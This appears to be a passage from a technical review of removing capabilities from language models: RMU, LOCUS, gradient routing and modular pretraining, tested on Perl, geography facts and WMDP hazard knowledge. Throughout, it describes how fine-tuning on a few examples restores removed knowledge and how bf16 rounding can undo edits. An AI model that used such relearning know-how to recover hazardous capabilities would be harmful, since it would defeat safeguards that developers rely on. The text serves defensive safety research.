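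*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this last pattern in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Some models regained little of the removed knowledge because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Models edited with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) had changed more selectively, and they regained 27 points of accuracy. RMU trains a model to move its activations on target texts towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other texts close to their old values.

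Differences in starting accuracy can also mislead. If relearning raises one edited model from 30% to 55% and another from 45% to 60%, the first regains more accuracy but the second ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this by saving each model after every pass through the training data, running relearning on every saved version, and comparing versions that had almost the same accuracy before relearning.

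When a capability is deleted by transferring weights, the donor is a convenient reference because it has the same architecture and should lack the capability. An experimenter could fine-tune the donor and the edited recipient on the same few examples. If the recipient learned much faster, its remaining weights would probably still contain part of the capability. Zhao and colleagues report no such test, although their bias experiment would suit it well. The original model never had the stereotype training, so it could provide a baseline for how quickly a model first learns the bias.

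### Removing one programming language

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested removal methods that don't use a donor model lacking the capability. They looked for an edit that removed a harmless stand-in capability, withstood attempts to restore it, and left related skills intact. None of the methods met all three requirements.

One capability Proud and Fram tried to remove was Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl programs. They ran the model's programs on 33 problems, with four attempts at each. They allowed success rates in Python and Bash to fall by at most 10 percentage points each, and also limited damage to general text.

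Applying RMU to all 36 layers reduced the model's Perl ability slowly at first, then suddenly. The share of working programs fell from 93.9% to 45.5% over the first 367 training steps, then to 11.4% over the next six. RepNoise, a method that pushes the activations for the target towards random noise, was even more abrupt. In each of eight runs, the share of Perl performance lost rose from 55–64% to 76–93% in a single step.

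Three of the five runs that edited all layers with RMU and tried to stop at a set loss of Perl exceeded the Bash limit before reaching it. Proud and Fram then added Bash examples to the protected text, but all five new runs exceeded the limit first. The two sets of runs differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the added examples made the damage worse, only that they didn't solve the problem. The damage to Bash fits the earlier finding that edits do most damage to skills close to the target, since Perl borrows heavily from shell languages such as Bash.

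When Proud and Fram edited only one layer, they found a saved version in all five runs that had lost at least half of its Perl performance without exceeding any limit. Edits to more layers produced such a version in at most two of five runs. The number of layers may not explain this difference, because the edits also differed in strength and in which layers they changed. The single-layer edits were also easy to partly reverse, since training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five edited models.

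Facts were easier to remove cleanly than Perl. When the target was facts about who directed which films, every choice of layers gave a clean removal in at least two of five runs.

The probabilities a model assigned to correct programs were a poor guide to whether it could write them. Proud and Fram compared RepNoise with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes target answers less likely than they were in the original model. When each method had lowered the average log-probability of a token in the correct programs by about 0.249, which cuts its typical probability by 22%, the RepNoise models had lost at least 76% of their Perl performance and the NPO models only 8% to 15%. CNT also uses next-word probabilities to choose weights, so anyone using it to remove a programming language would need to run the edited model's programs to check that the ability is gone.

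### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't state

A model can fail one kind of question about a fact and pass another. Proud and Fram used RMU to remove geography facts from two Qwen3 models. After the deepest edits, the models gave the correct completion the highest probability for only 47% to 60% of the facts. They then asked the models about each candidate answer separately, with questions like "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? Answer Yes or No." The candidate with the highest probability of "Yes" was correct for every fact in all eight runs.

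These were not gentle edits that had stopped too early, since every one had already exceeded the limits on damage to other abilities.

Two other models, which Proud and Fram trained to decline geography questions, also recognised answers they wouldn't state. They declined all 159 test questions. In the yes-or-no format, they picked the correct answer 90.8% of the time when it was among the candidates, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model. This evidence is weaker because a smaller model supplied the candidates. Always choosing that model's most frequent suggestion would have been right for 85.2% of all the facts, slightly more than the edited models' 83.7%.

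A removal test should therefore check for the capability with several kinds of task. For rhyming, the tasks could be writing a verse, choosing the line that completes a couplet, and judging whether two words rhyme.

### Changes that disappear when the model is saved

Programs usually store each weight as a 32-bit number during training, but developers often release the finished model in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Saving in bf16 rounds every weight to the nearest value the format can represent, which can erase a small change.

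Near 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.000061 apart. Starting from the stored value 0.01233, a small and a larger change have these results:

| Change in training | Value before saving | Value after saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01234 | 0.01233 |
| 0.00010 | 0.01243 | 0.01245 |

The smaller change disappears and the larger one grows slightly. In general, a change away from zero disappears if it is less than half the distance to the next value:

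|Δw| < 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 8)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. This limit is always between about 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight.

Rounding a model's weights when saving it can weaken a removal. In Proud and Fram's early Perl runs with two training methods, correct programs became less likely, but the drop in likelihood was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models during training. Rounding can also undo some relearning. With eight examples and the smallest training steps, about 82% of the recovered Perl performance was missing when they ran the model in 16-bit form. With steps ten times as large, nearly all of the recovered performance remained. A relearning test with very small steps can therefore make a removal seem more durable than it is. The 16-bit models also calculated at lower precision, so rounding of the stored weights may not explain the whole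 difference.

Copying a weight in full avoids rounding when both models use the same number format, because the format can already represent the donor's value. If the weight is moved only part of the way toward that value, rounding can still erase the edit. For example, if the donor's weight is 1% larger than the recipient's and the scaling factor is 0.1, the weight changes by only 0.1% and is rounded back to its original value.

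### Locating the capability first

Proud and Fram also tested whether first locating a capability's weights or internal features makes its removal more selective. None of the four methods they tested clearly beat edits that skipped this step.

| Method | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, which splits weight matrices into components | 34 facts in a model with 67 million weights | No setting removed the facts without other damage |
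| tPD, a version that looks for components of a chosen capability | Film directors in Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy fell from 90% to between 66% and 70% before related facts suffered |
| PISCES, which edits features linked to a concept | Harry Potter and Ireland in Gemma-2-2B | Edits resisted relearning, but so did several edits to random features |
| Resetting embedding rows | 27 facts in a model with 67 million weights | Recall fell to 6%, but a donor's rows restored most of it |

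Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy on the film facts by about 70 points, far more than tPD did. But Proud and Fram didn't check the damage to other abilities after a drop that large, so the comparison doesn't show which method was more selective.

The embedding experiment includes a weight transfer. An embedding row is the list of numbers that represents one token when it enters the model. Proud and Fram reset 140 rows for the names involved in the facts, then tried to replace them with rows from another model, the donor. They used about 42,000 other tokens to fit a linear map from the donor's embeddings to the recipient's, and applied it to the donor's 140 rows. Those rows contain 107,520 numbers, or about 0.16% of the model.

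Recall rose to 82% with one donor and 77% with another, but only to 41% and 29% when the map was restricted to rotating and rescaling the rows.

This may not mean that the facts had survived in the recipient's other layers, because much of the recovered knowledge could have come with the donor rows. As a control, Proud and Fram put donor rows into a reference model whose training data left out the relevant names, and recall rose from 3% to 60%. The control is also unusually good evidence that transferred rows can add a capability, since the recipient had little chance to learn the facts beforehand.

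### What should also happen with a donor's weights

Proud and Fram didn't remove any capability by copying weights from a donor that lacked it, so their results apply to CNT only by inference. A model edited by CNT could well recognise facts that it no longer states, because CNT scores weights by their effect on a particular set of prompts. If those prompts all ask for a fact in the same way, the loss does not reward removing it from answers to other kinds of question.

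Fast relearning is also likely. Even the bias removal left about 98% of the recipient's weights unchanged, and some of them may still support the old behaviour. No one has tested how fast a capability returns after a transfer.

It is less clear whether copying would cause a sudden collapse. RMU and RepNoise push activations towards random values, whereas copying every weight from a working donor produces a working model. Some intermediate mixtures may still work badly, as Wang found for the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5.

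Damage to a neighbouring skill should depend on whether the donor has that skill. If the donor writes good Bash but no Perl, the weights that serve both languages may still support Bash after the copy, whereas copying them from a donor that lacks both could remove both. Finding a donor that lacks only the target skill may be the hardest part of such an edit.

The poor results of the four localization methods don't show how well path scores work. CNT's selection removed bias far better than a random selection did, but nobody has tested whether it also makes the removal harder to reverse.

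### Restricting both the weights and the direction

*Where, What, and How to Forget* presents LOCUS, a more elaborate way to locate and remove a capability without a donor. It uses contrast pairs, as CNT does, and proceeds in three stages:

1. Swap activations between the two prompts to find the parts of the model that affect the capability, first by layer and then by matrix. Within those matrices, select the 1% of weights with the largest product of weight and gradient.
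2. Find the main directions in which the activations for the two prompts differ. Take out the part that overlaps with directions important for ordinary text, and stop the matrices from responding to what remains.
3. Train the selected weights against the capability for 100 steps, after removing the part of each gradient that would affect other abilities.

The second stage replaces each weight matrix W with

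W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

where the columns of Q are the remaining directions, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the edit. For example, suppose the capability's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary text uses (0, 1). Taking out the overlap leaves (0.6, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. At full strength, a row of weights (3, 4) then becomes (0, 4). It ignores the first input and responds to the second as before.

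The main test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model kept 95.8% of its performance on five general tests, and its MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 64.9. Gradient ascent, the unlearning method described earlier, reached 39.8% on WMDP but reportedly kept only 87.4% of general performance. Calculating that figure from the individual scores gives about 79%, so the reported averages are not fully consistent, but LOCUS kept more general performance by either figure.

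The edits were fairly specific. Removing the biology knowledge lowered accuracy by 27 points on the biology questions but by less than one point on the chemistry and security questions. Increasing the share of editable weights from 1% to 5% lowered average accuracy by only another 2.4 points and reduced general performance by 4.3 points.

For small and medium numbers of modules, editing the chosen modules also had a greater effect than editing the same number of random ones. This is better evidence for the choice of location than Lee, Hwang and colleagues found in their experiments, where random locations did just as well. But the control matches only the number of modules, not the size of the change or the damage to other abilities.

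The relearning test fine-tuned each edited model on 100 biology questions and tested it on others. The unedited model had scored 64.8%.

| Method | Before relearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 99% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 97% |
| Representation-based editing | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 96% |
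| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% | 76% |

LOCUS clearly slowed the recovery, but three quarters of the lost accuracy still returned within 100 steps. The experiment didn't include a comparison model that had never learned the material, so it can't show how much of the regained accuracy came from remaining knowledge and how much from new learning. It also didn't include a relearning test after an equally strong edit to randomly chosen weights, so the slower recovery may come from the training method rather than from which weights were edited.

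The removal looked more successful when measured inside the model. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the later layers of the unedited model about 76% of the time, but from the layers LOCUS had edited only about 31.5% of the time, close to guessing. However, brief fine-tuning restored much of the ability to answer, so a simple classifier's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

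### Confining a capability during training

Finding a capability afterwards is hard partly because ordinary training spreads it over weights that also do other work. Gradient routing, which dates from 2024, avoids this by deciding in advance which weights will learn the capability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each transformer block, it reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the capability. Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled the text. If the aim is to confine knowledge of biology, the rules are:

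| Text | Weights in use | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Afterwards, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. The same operation damaged the model in CNT's comparison, but here the remaining weights have been trained to work without the reserved ones.

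They tested the method on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The method reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. They compared it with RMU and with two models trained without the biology articles, one of which was also trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model does.

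| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, SGTM removed biology about as thoroughly as never training on it. Part of this result may be because the SGTM model was slightly weaker overall, since its loss on general text was also higher. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with less-trained filtered models of similar general quality, the later part of its recovery matched that of the model trained without only biology. SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

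The method also tolerates missing labels. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes them too. Leakage of Spanish into the other weights decreased as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though even the largest of these models is tiny.

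### Modules that can be switched off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several capabilities and larger models. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small network for each capability beside every feed-forward network. Text about a capability always trains that capability's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. The developer can later switch each module on or off, so one training run with four modules gives 16 combinations.

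In a model with 800 million weights, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues scored each result by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the edited model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A model never trained on a subject still scores above 0, because general knowledge of language helps it predict the text.

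When all the training text was labelled, GRAM came close to separate models trained without the unwanted data, and needed only a fifth of the computing for five combinations. Its advantage over filtering was clearest when only half the text was labelled. On capabilities the models were meant to lack, GRAM scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the filtered models. Filtering can't remove unwanted text that isn't labelled, so the filtered models still learned the subject.

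Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while the fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. GRAM matched filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the largest sizes had only one run each.

A simpler alternative did almost as well in many of these tests. It trained a shared model without the four subjects and then a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Its main weakness was that performance fell when several adapters were active at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together.

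Switching a module on resembles an ideal weight transfer, since the developer knows which weights to add and has trained the rest of the model to work with or without them. But the method has to be part of the original training, so it can't be used on existing models. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, which Proud and Fram found does not reliably predict whether a model can write working programs. They also didn't test the models after instruction tuning, which could spread a confined capability into the shared weights.
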